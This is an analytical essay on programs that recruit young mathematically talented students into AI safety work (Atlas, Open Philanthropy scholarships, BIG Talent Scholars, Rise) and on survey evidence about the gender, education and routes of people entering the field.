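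These results show that the fellows enjoyed the program and remembered what it taught them, but not whether it changed what they went on to do. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would have made a good comparison group, and with thousands of applicants there must have been many of them.

Atlas told applicants that it wanted to develop students' thinking and help them pursue their own values, not change their career plans. But its main funder, Open Philanthropy, listed its grants to Atlas under efforts to grow the community of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks.

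One fellow argued for Atlas on the funder's terms, estimating that there were fewer than 500 full-time alignment researchers and that perhaps 60 Atlas fellows planned to study computer science, mathematics or something similar. If one in ten of those fellows became alignment researchers, the field would grow by a little over 1 percent. At a cost of $10 million, that would be about $1.7 million per researcher, and more if some of them would have joined the field anyway. Whether that is a good price depends on how good the researchers are and what the other fellows go on to do, which nobody could have known in 2023.

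In November 2023, Vollmer announced in a letter that there would be no more programs, and gave three reasons. He had hoped to expand to hundreds of students a year, but funders were no longer likely to pay for that. The program had helped talented young people take on ambitious projects, but "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped". Because AI was advancing so quickly, he and other staff thought they could do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

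The last reason is serious for anyone who wants to recruit teenagers into AI safety. A 16-year-old who attended Atlas in 2022 would normally finish a first degree around 2028, while Vollmer and his colleagues could start work immediately.

### Scholarships for students from abroad

Open Philanthropy also ran a scholarship for students who didn't count as domestic at leading American and British universities. It was meant for applicants with exceptional academic records who hoped to do as much good as possible in their careers. The first round was for degrees starting in 2022, according to *Announcing the Open Philanthropy Undergraduate Scholarship*. By the third and last round, the eligible universities were eight in the United States, including Stanford and Caltech, and three in Britain (Oxford, Cambridge and Imperial College London).

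Foreign students usually have fewer scholarships to choose from. Coefficient Giving's *Undergraduate Scholarships* also notes that most of the American universities on the list considered foreign applicants' finances when deciding whom to admit. A student who needed a lot of aid could lose a place to a slightly weaker applicant who needed none. An outside scholarship could therefore help a student get in as well as pay for university.

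For this to work, students had to know about the scholarship before they applied to university. In the first round, the earliest deadline was October 1, and successful applicants heard back in mid to late October. A commenter asked why anyone would go through a complicated application in another country without knowing whether they could afford to go. In the third round, the main deadline was August 18, and results came in early September. Students who met that deadline and won a scholarship for the United States also got individual help with their university applications.

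The size of each scholarship depended on the family's finances and the strength of the application, so a rich foreign student could apply but might get little. Americans applying to American universities couldn't get a scholarship, even if they were poor. Open Philanthropy's *Undergraduate Scholarships 2022* (2022) gives a total of about $2.2 million for that year, and the organization spent about $2.4 million on another round.

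Open Philanthropy made only seven scholarship offers in 2022/23 and expected to make significantly fewer the following year because it had become stricter about what it would fund. The program is now permanently closed. There seems to be no published list of the countries its scholars came from.

Kafuko, who commented on the program, argued that the same money could help many more students in Africa. Four years at Harvard cost over $300,000, enough by Kafuko's estimate to put 50 students through top African universities. Harvard is a poor example, since Open Philanthropy generally didn't fund students there, but other expensive American universities were on its list. If the aim is to educate as many able students as possible, Kafuko's argument is hard to answer. Open Philanthropy's scholarship, like Atlas, had the narrower aim of bringing more people into work on catastrophic risks. Open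 Philanthropy could still have asked whether universities in Nairobi or Accra might produce a few of those people at a fiftieth of the price.

### Medallists who can't afford to go

Research by Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule found that olympiad contestants from poorer countries are less likely to become mathematicians than equally good ones from richer countries. The two co-founded the Global Talent Fund, which in 2023 launched a scholarship program now called BIG Talent Scholars. The program began with 30 students in 2024 and added 47 in 2025, according to XTX Markets (2026), a trading firm that has promised the fund $40 million. More than 80 percent of the scholars are at Oxford or Cambridge, and one in three mathematics students who started at Trinity College, Cambridge, in 2025 holds one of the awards.

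The conditions vary between universities. University of Warwick's *GTF BIG (Backing Invisible Geniuses) Scholarship Programme* offered six places for 2026 to students who met these conditions:

- a medal from the IMO, EGMO or one of four science olympiads
- overseas status for tuition fees
- a case for financial support
- an offer from one of four departments, including mathematics and computer science

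*New scholarships launched for Olympiad medallists to study at Cambridge*, from St John's College, Cambridge, announces full funding for two medallists who need it. Winners get three years' tuition, £13,000 a year for living costs and another £2,000 a year for travel and education.

These scholarships directly address a lack of money, the obstacle that former IMO contestants from developing countries mentioned most often. Students also avoid American visa rules, though they still need a British visa. Including EGMO gives girls a second way to qualify, which matters because only about one IMO contestant in nine is a girl.

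However, students need a medal to apply, which excludes talented students whose countries send no olympiad team and contestants who receive an honorable mention. The fund tries to reach such students separately, through grants and partnerships with educators in more than 50 countries, as University of Bristol's *Social venture co-founded by Bristol academic receives multi-million dollar funding* also describes. Unlike Atlas and Open Philanthropy's scholarship, the fund is still growing. The new money will pay for 50 scholars a year for three years, starting in 2026, as well as olympiad training and research.

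### Rise

Rise looked for talent without relying on olympiads. Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, funded it in partnership with the Rhodes Trust, which runs the Rhodes Scholarship at Oxford. Applicants were 15 to 17 years old and had to show that they wanted to serve others. One 2024 winner had built a street-cleaning robot in Nigeria, and another had designed a less harmful material for fishing nets.

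Rise (2024) reports that the 100 winners of that year had 49 nationalities. They included the first winners from Ethiopia and Sudan, which had never sent a team to the IMO as of 2020. Over four years, Rise selected 400 winners and 1,600 finalists from 103 countries and nationalities. Winners could get mentoring, a laptop or tablet, project funding and a need-based scholarship.

Rise's application usually included video answers, but applicants could write them instead if they had no camera or if uploading video would cost too much. Students without a device with internet access could ask for a paper form. These small measures help students who have heard of a program but otherwise couldn't apply. None of the other three programs seems to have offered anything similar.

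Someone recruiting mathematicians into AI safety couldn't simply copy Rise, because a good community project doesn't show that a student can do technical research. Rise closed applications before choosing its 2023–24 winners, according to its FAQ, and it isn't clear whether there will be another round.

### What to pay for, and whom to pay

The four programs made quite different choices about money and eligibility.

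| Program | Who could apply | What it paid | Awards | Countries reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | High school students anywhere | The same sum for every fellow, plus the camp | 111 fellows in 2022 | 18 |
| Open Philanthropy scholarship | Students without domestic status at listed universities | University costs, depending on need and merit | 7 offers in 2022/23 | none |
| BIG Talent Scholars | Mainly olympiad medallists | Tuition and living costs, with a test of need at Warwick | 77 scholars by 2025 | 32 |
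| Rise | Anyone aged 15 to 17 | Scholarships depending on need, plus other support | 400 winners by 2024 | 103, including finalists |

Atlas could have saved some money by taking parents' finances into account. If its poll was representative, excluding fellows whose parents were paying for everything would have saved about 13 percent of the awards. A sliding scale would have saved more. But the staff would have had to check family finances in 18 countries, and some students with rich parents who wouldn't help them pay would have received less.

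Some universities promise to cover whatever a family can't afford, but may reduce their own grant if a student brings money from elsewhere, so that an outside scholarship benefits the university rather than the student. Open Philanthropy generally didn't fund students at seven American colleges that already met foreign students' full financial need, including Harvard and MIT. Atlas fellows could get around the problem of reduced grants by spending their award on something other than tuition.

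A $50,000 scholarship can leave much of the cost of an American degree uncovered. By Kafuko's figure, it would pay for about eight months at Harvard, and one fellow expected to graduate with around $150,000 of debt despite receiving it. A student with no other support needs the whole cost covered, as at Warwick. But even $10,000 is more than a student needs to attend a summer camp. A student with a full-time summer job might lose about $1,000 in wages by attending, so a program that paid for travel and replaced those wages would remove most of the financial reasons to decline.

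The money saved could fund the search for applicants. Atlas paid $500 for any successful nomination, including one from a school that already had several fellows. It could have paid more for the first successful applicant from a school or country, which would have given people a reason to look in new places.

Without data on who applied, nobody can tell whether that would have worked. Open Philanthropy collected information about its applicants' finances but had a good reason not to publish it, because it made only seven offers in a year and readers might have recognized individual students. Atlas had thousands of applicants and could have published totals without identifying anyone. It would have needed to add only two questions to its form, asking whether the applicant had ever entered an olympiad and whether either parent had been to university.

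## The people who enter AI safety: what surveys show and how much these channels explain

Like Atlas's figures, surveys of people already working in AI safety don't seem to include parents' income, parents' education or contest results, so nobody knows how many AI safety researchers did well on the AMC or grew up poor. There are decent figures on gender and some on universities, and two surveys asked people what led them into the work.

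### Men and women

The most quoted figure comes from AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers about 125 alignment researchers, most of them under 30. It puts the ratio of men to women at about 9 to 1, although one heading gives the sample as 84 percent male. The figures can both be right if about 9 percent were women and the other 7 percent gave a different answer or none.

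Nearly all of these researchers found the survey through a post on LessWrong. Alignment researchers who don't read the forum had little chance of taking part, and the forum's readers may be more male than the field.

MATS has better data on newcomers because it can count everyone who applies. For its winter 2023–24 program, 4.6 men applied for every woman, and the ratio fell to 2.6 for summer 2024. MATS thought this might reflect a large recent change in who was entering the field. The newest researchers in AE Studio's survey also seem to have been less male than the rest, with roughly five men to each woman.

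Two years of later data support MATS's suggestion. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers four programs, the last in summer 2026. The table includes only applicants who stated a gender. Applicants counted as passing if they met the mentors' standard for a place, which MATS had to approximate for the first two programs.

| MATS program | Applicants | Share who were women | Men who passed | Women who passed |
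|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 517 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8.0 | 845 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9.0 | 700 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10.0 | 1,373 | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

The rise from 24 to 31 percent is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But around four in ten applicants have no recorded gender, and if women became more willing to answer, that would explain some of the rise. MATS also can't tell whether the rise came from a change in its outreach or in the pool of interested people.

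Across the four programs, men and women passed at nearly the same rate (8.2 and 7.8 percent), a difference well within chance. Nearly all of the gender gap among people who pass therefore already exists among the applicants. In the AMC, by contrast, girls enter almost as often as boys but make up a smaller share of the higher scorers. The similar pass rates in the four programs don't prove equal treatment, since the women who applied may have been stronger or weaker on average than the men.

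AI safety would have a gender gap even without recruiting through olympiads, because it hires programmers and physicists, and about 80 percent of people in software engineering and physics are men. MATS's latest applicants are less male than the professions many of them come from. The gap also depends on the kind of work. Among 719 applicants to two MATS programs in 2024 and early 2025, mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, leaned most towards men, and AI governance leaned most towards women. A program that recruits only through mathematics will probably send people mainly to the kinds of work that are more male.

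For comparison, the research organization Rethink Priorities found in 2020 that 71 percent of respondents to its survey of the effective altruism movement were male and 76 percent were white. Many people have come to AI safety through that movement, but most of its members work on other things.

### Universities, countries and families

Open Philanthropy surveyed people in longtermist work in late 2020. It invited 242 people whom its staff and advisers considered especially promising, and didn't try to get a representative sample. The 217 who filled in the form, which took two to three hours, received $200 each. Many worked or planned to work on risks from AI, but others were interested in biosecurity or in building up the effective altruism movement.

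According to Open Philanthropy, 61 percent of these people had attended one of the 15 top-ranked universities in the world, and 44 percent had done so as undergraduates. Only about 15 percent of respondents to the much larger 2019 EA Survey had been undergraduates at the same universities. This difference could mean that graduates of these universities are much more likely to do this work, or it could reflect whom the advisers knew, since an adviser who had studied or worked at Stanford would know more people from there. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

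MIT stands out among these universities because it supplied more than twice as many respondents per undergraduate as Oxford or Cambridge. MIT has about 4,500 undergraduates and supplied 7 percent of the respondents, while Oxford and Cambridge each have about 12,000 and each supplied 8 percent. MIT recruits olympiad contestants, so former contestants could account for some of the difference, but so could its concentration on technical subjects.

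MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives applicants' education but not their universities. In every program, at most 2 percent of applicants had never been to college. The share with doctoral-level education rose from 20 percent in program 6.0 to 28 percent in program 9.0, although MATS describes its pool as moving towards people with fewer formal credentials. The share then fell to 8 percent in program 10.0, but the categories listed for that program add up to only 75 percent, so the drop may just reflect missing records.

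None of these sources gives the country where people were born or went to school. A list of universities is a poor substitute, because a student from Mumbai and a student from Boston can both appear as MIT graduates. We therefore can't tell whether AI safety loses talented people from poorer countries, as mathematics does.

The family backgrounds of people in AI safety are also unmeasured, but those of researchers in general are a useful comparison. In *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty*, Morgan and colleagues (2022) surveyed 7,204 professors in eight disciplines at American universities and found that they were up to 25 times as likely as other Americans to have a parent with a PhD. The rate was nearly twice as high at prestigious universities and had hardly changed in 50 years.

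Most of those professors presumably never competed in a mathematics olympiad. If a survey found that a quarter of AI safety researchers had a parent with a PhD, that couldn't be attributed to SPARC or the AMC, because the share would be similar in an ordinary academic department. To show that contests add to this pattern, the survey would have to find that researchers who came through contests had more educated parents than colleagues with similar degrees who didn't.

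### How many people credit the camps

The 2020 survey also asked people to name the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. Open Philanthropy received 867 answers, including organizations, medical school and "my mom". Respondents then rated 34 organizations, pieces of writing and discussion groups.

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists ten influences that did especially well, including the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, local and university groups, and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky. CFAR, where SPARC began, is also listed, but mainly for its workshops and its programs with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Neither SPARC nor ESPR is on the list.

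Some respondents may still have credited the camps, because Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scores on each measure. It worried that lower scores would make small programs look worse than the evidence justified. Even CFAR, which came fourth among the organizations and people named as top factors, was named by fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents. The survey's timing also made camp alumni less likely to be included, since a 16-year-old at the first European camp in 2016 was only 20 when the survey went out, and most people took two to four years to come to the advisers' attention.

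Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives counts from a later survey. In 2023, Open Philanthropy surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies and some promising people early in their careers. This table shows how many listed each influence among their top four without being prompted.

| Influence | People who named it | Share |
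|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| ESPR | 7 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship | 6 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

SPARC doesn't appear in the published list, where the lowest count is five. Unless Asya counted it under another heading, at most four people named it. The three programs for teenagers therefore had at most 17 mentions together, from about 5 percent of respondents.

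Atlas got seven mentions, one more than MATS, which is a respectable number for a camp with about 30 places. But some of the mentions may have come from staff. The first Atlas fellows were still teenagers in 2023, and one of the people whose careers Asya describes taught at the camp. He met a colleague there who later brought him to 80,000 Hours to make videos.

Some of the survey's respondents came through organizations that do this kind of recruiting, and all respondents knew who was running the survey. Asya acknowledges in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that this may have led people to think of programs the funder had supported. That would tend to inflate the numbers for ESPR and Atlas, which it had funded. The numbers for camps like these could also be too low, because people may forget a camp they attended at 17 or credit the university group it led them to join.

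Yudkowsky's writing received more than twice as many mentions as the three programs could have received combined. Some of the 37 people who mentioned it had presumably read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the novel that field-builders have given to olympiad contestants. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, read it in high school. But the survey doesn't show how anyone got the book, and most of its readers didn't find it through an olympiad.

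Before these surveys, the evidence was mostly personal impressions. Buck (2020), in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, wrote that "a decent number" of SPARC and ESPR alumni had gone on to work directly on important problems, but gave no figure. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied that he hadn't seen data from SPARC and that it could change his mind about outreach to teenagers. SPARC has run for 15 summers and still doesn't seem to have published any such data.

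### What a small channel can do to the whole

Suppose that a fraction *s* of the people entering AI safety come through some channel, such as the camps. The share of women in the field is then

*s* × (share of women in the channel) + (1 − *s*) × (share of women elsewhere)

Suppose women make up 11 percent of the people who enter AI safety through mathematics competitions, as at a recent International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and 30 percent of those who enter by other routes. If a tenth of entrants come through competitions, women make up 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 30 = 28.1 percent of the field. If half do, the share is 20.5 percent. Each additional tenth of entrants from competitions lowers women's share by 1.9 percentage points.

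Nobody has measured *s*, but we can roughly estimate how large it could be for the camps. SPARC, FABRIC's camps and Atlas have had about 1,000 students in total, allowing for some overlap. Organizations that work on AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. The table shows what would follow if different shares of the alumni had joined that workforce.

| Alumni working in AI safety | People | Share of the field | Women in the field |
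|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 5% | 29.1% |
| 10% | 100 | 9% | 28.3% |
| 20% | 200 | 18% | 26.5% |

The estimate of 1,100 leaves out many academics and others who do safety research elsewhere, and counting them would make the camps' share smaller. The last row is also hard to believe, because many alumni are still students and others went into trading, software or mathematics. The 2023 survey suggests something closer to the first row. If that's right, the camps lowered women's share of the field by about one percentage point, and by less if they admitted more girls than the IMO does.

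The formula also limits how much the contests could explain of the 9 to 1 ratio of men to women in AE Studio's survey, which means about 10 percent women. Even if every researcher had come through a channel that was 11 percent female, the share of women would still have been 11 percent. The researchers who came by other routes must therefore have been overwhelmingly male as well.

A much larger group did well in contests and never attended a camp. An AMC high scorer might study computer science at MIT, join a university group there and end up in AI safety without having heard of SPARC. If half of all entrants were former high scorers, and 19 percent of those were women, as in the 2007 results, the field would be 24.5 percent female. That would be a noticeable effect, but the camps wouldn't have caused it, and admitting equal numbers of boys and girls to a camp would do little to change it.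 Someone would have to ask entrants for their contest results to find out whether half is close to the true share.

The same formula works for parents' education or country of birth, but there isn't even a rough figure to put into it.

### Recruits who would have come anyway

The formula describes who is in the field, but not who would be in it without the channel, because some recruits would have found another way in.

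In a hypothetical field of 1,000 entrants, 100 came through a camp. Women are 11 of those 100 and 270 of the other 900, or 28.1 percent of the total. If the camp had never existed and 60 of its recruits had entered anyway, with the same share of women among them, the field would have 960 people and be 28.8 percent female. The camp would then have lowered women's share by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if none of its recruits would have entered without it. It would also have added only 40 people, so a funder who divided its cost by 100 would underestimate the cost of each added person by more than half.

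In this example the camp lowers women's share of the field but slightly raises their number. The camp harms women's chances only if the extra men take places that women would have had. That could well happen in AI safety, where places are scarce. MATS had about 2,200 applicants in 2026 and made around 120 offers.

No one knows how many camp students would have entered AI safety without the camps, but there are reasons to think many would have. The camps have advertised on LessWrong, and a teenager who reads LessWrong has already found one of the main places where people discuss AI safety. Open Philanthropy reports that most of its survey respondents found these ideas without a camp, at a median age of 20, and that 27 percent had heard of them by 18.

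Surveys of successful people are a poor way to settle this. They miss the students who attended a camp and lost interest, as Rose points out, and respondents have to guess how their lives would have gone otherwise. A 2024 MATS survey of 72 alumni of its first four programs had the same problem. MATS reports that 78 percent of those who answered about their publications said the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. That number is hard to interpret because "possibly" could apply to almost any publication.

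A camp might also bring people in sooner. In the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy asked respondents for the best age to have heard of effective altruism and related ideas, and the median answer was about 16. Many wished they had known before choosing what to study, and only five said they would have preferred to hear later. This is some evidence for reaching teenagers, although people who like where they ended up will naturally wish they had started earlier.

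Buck thought teenagers might be easier to persuade than adults, and less likely to enter the field some other way. But they take longer to become useful. If work done a year later is worth 10 percent less, recruiting a student four years younger is worth 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, as much. Buck thought lower costs could make up for that. Peter Hurford replied that students have four years of college in which to lose interest, and that good students may sound enthusiastic to please adults. Todd also preferred recruiting at top universities, where a student can act on advice almost immediately. In the 2023 survey, university groups had about five times as many mentions as the three programs for teenagers could have had in total, but the groups also reached far more people.

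### Recruits who bring in others

A small channel could still matter if its first recruits went on to run organizations, hire people like themselves and introduce their friends. Suppose every two recruits bring in, on average, one person who would otherwise have stayed away, and those people bring in others at the same rate. Each direct recruit then accounts for 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 people, including themselves, so a channel that directly supplied 4 percent of the field would account for 8 percent. If the people they brought in were also 11 percent female, women's share of the field would be 28.5 percent. For the channel to account for half the field, each direct recruit would need to have brought in, directly or indirectly, more than eleven others on average.

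There is good evidence that personal connections matter in AI safety. In the 2020 survey, about 36 percent of first encounters with these ideas involved someone the respondent knew. Rose attributes roughly 30 percent of the categorized credit to particular people. Max, one of Asya's examples, met a researcher at a retreat who offered him a job teaching on a course run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. That led to an internship there, during which he met someone who later hired him.

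The evidence that contest alumni have used these connections to bring in other contest alumni is much weaker. No single person introduced more than two of the 217 respondents to these ideas. None of the eight career summaries in Asya's article mentions a contest or attending SPARC, ESPR or Atlas as a student. Eight people chosen by a funder are too small and selective a sample to show that such backgrounds are rare, but their careers do show that people reach the field in many other ways.

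Referrals needn't make the field more male, either. In the 2020 EA Survey, respondents who weren't men were much more likely than men to have first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew. A woman who enters AI safety could therefore widen the field further by introducing others to it. In winter 2023–24, MATS had about 12 male mentors for every female mentor and about 4 male participants for every female participant. Mentors since then have also been mostly male but, judging by pass rates, don't seem to have favored male applicants.

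It is also unclear whether the camps brought mathematicians into AI safety or the field already favored them. People already working on AI safety helped to create SPARC, and they chose to look for students in mathematics. If the field has many mathematicians today, that may be because its founders liked mathematics. In that case, the camps and the field resemble each other because the same people shaped both.

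### How much later programs care about mathematics

Later programs could also have copied the camps' preference for mathematical talent. One test is MATS's 2026 selection, because MATS published the formula it used to choose among applicants for experimental research on AI systems.

| What MATS scored | Weight |
|---|---|
| Research skills | 50% |
| Machine learning engineering | 17.5% |
| Soft skills | 15% |
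| Software engineering | 10.5% |
| Mathematics | 7% |

An applicant with 10 out of 10 for mathematics would score only 0.35 points higher than an otherwise identical applicant with 5 out of 10. The same improvement in research skills would add 2.5 points, before an adjustment for the relevance of the applicant's experience. MATS doesn't explain what earns a high mathematics score, so an IMO medal may well count, but it couldn't make up for a lack of research experience. The formula doesn't apply to applicants who want to do theoretical work, and mathematics may count for more with them.

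OpenAI's notice for early-career researchers encourages olympiad contestants to apply, but there seems to be no evidence that the company got the idea from camps such as SPARC. An employer that wants people who are good at mathematics could easily think of recruiting contestants on its own.

People in alignment may still think that intelligence counts for more than it does. Berg and colleagues asked researchers which single quality makes someone most effective, and how they thought others would answer. The researchers overestimated the number of colleagues who would choose high intelligence by a factor of about two and a half, and underestimated how much others valued work ethic, collaboration and people skills. If newcomers have the same impression, some capable students may decide that a field full of olympiad medallists isn't for them. This is a guess, because the survey didn't include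 anyone who had stayed away.

### What hiring managers want

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Most interviewees worked on technical AI safety. MATS summarized its impressions and didn't count answers, so the results show what came up but not how often.

Organizations mainly lacked senior researchers who could supervise others. They had plenty of talented junior applicants but nobody with time to train them, so they wanted people who could work with little supervision from the start. They especially valued what MATS calls research taste, the ability to pick a promising question, keep the project to a sensible size and decide what to do next. They also mentioned navigating a large codebase and communicating well with other teams. For governance jobs, they wanted people who had seen how governments work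 from the inside.

They put the most trust in having worked with the person or hearing from a colleague who had, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant", according to one remark in the summary.

MATS's summary doesn't mention mathematics contests. The interviewers may not have asked about them, and a manager who wants good mathematicians might not think to say so. But contests can't test most of the skills on the list. Contestants work alone on problems chosen by someone else and known to have solutions, whereas researchers have to find a problem worth solving and may spend months on it with other people before learning whether it has an answer.

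Contest scores predict success in mathematical research, so they probably help predict success in AI safety research too. They are most useful early on, when a 16-year-old has no research to judge. By the time that person applies for a job, an employer can look at what they have done.

The jobs may also have changed by then. The interviewees expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical work, as AI systems take over more of it. They expected judgment, research taste and the ability to direct AI systems to become more valuable. Most students at the 2026 camps will still be at university when that change is expected.
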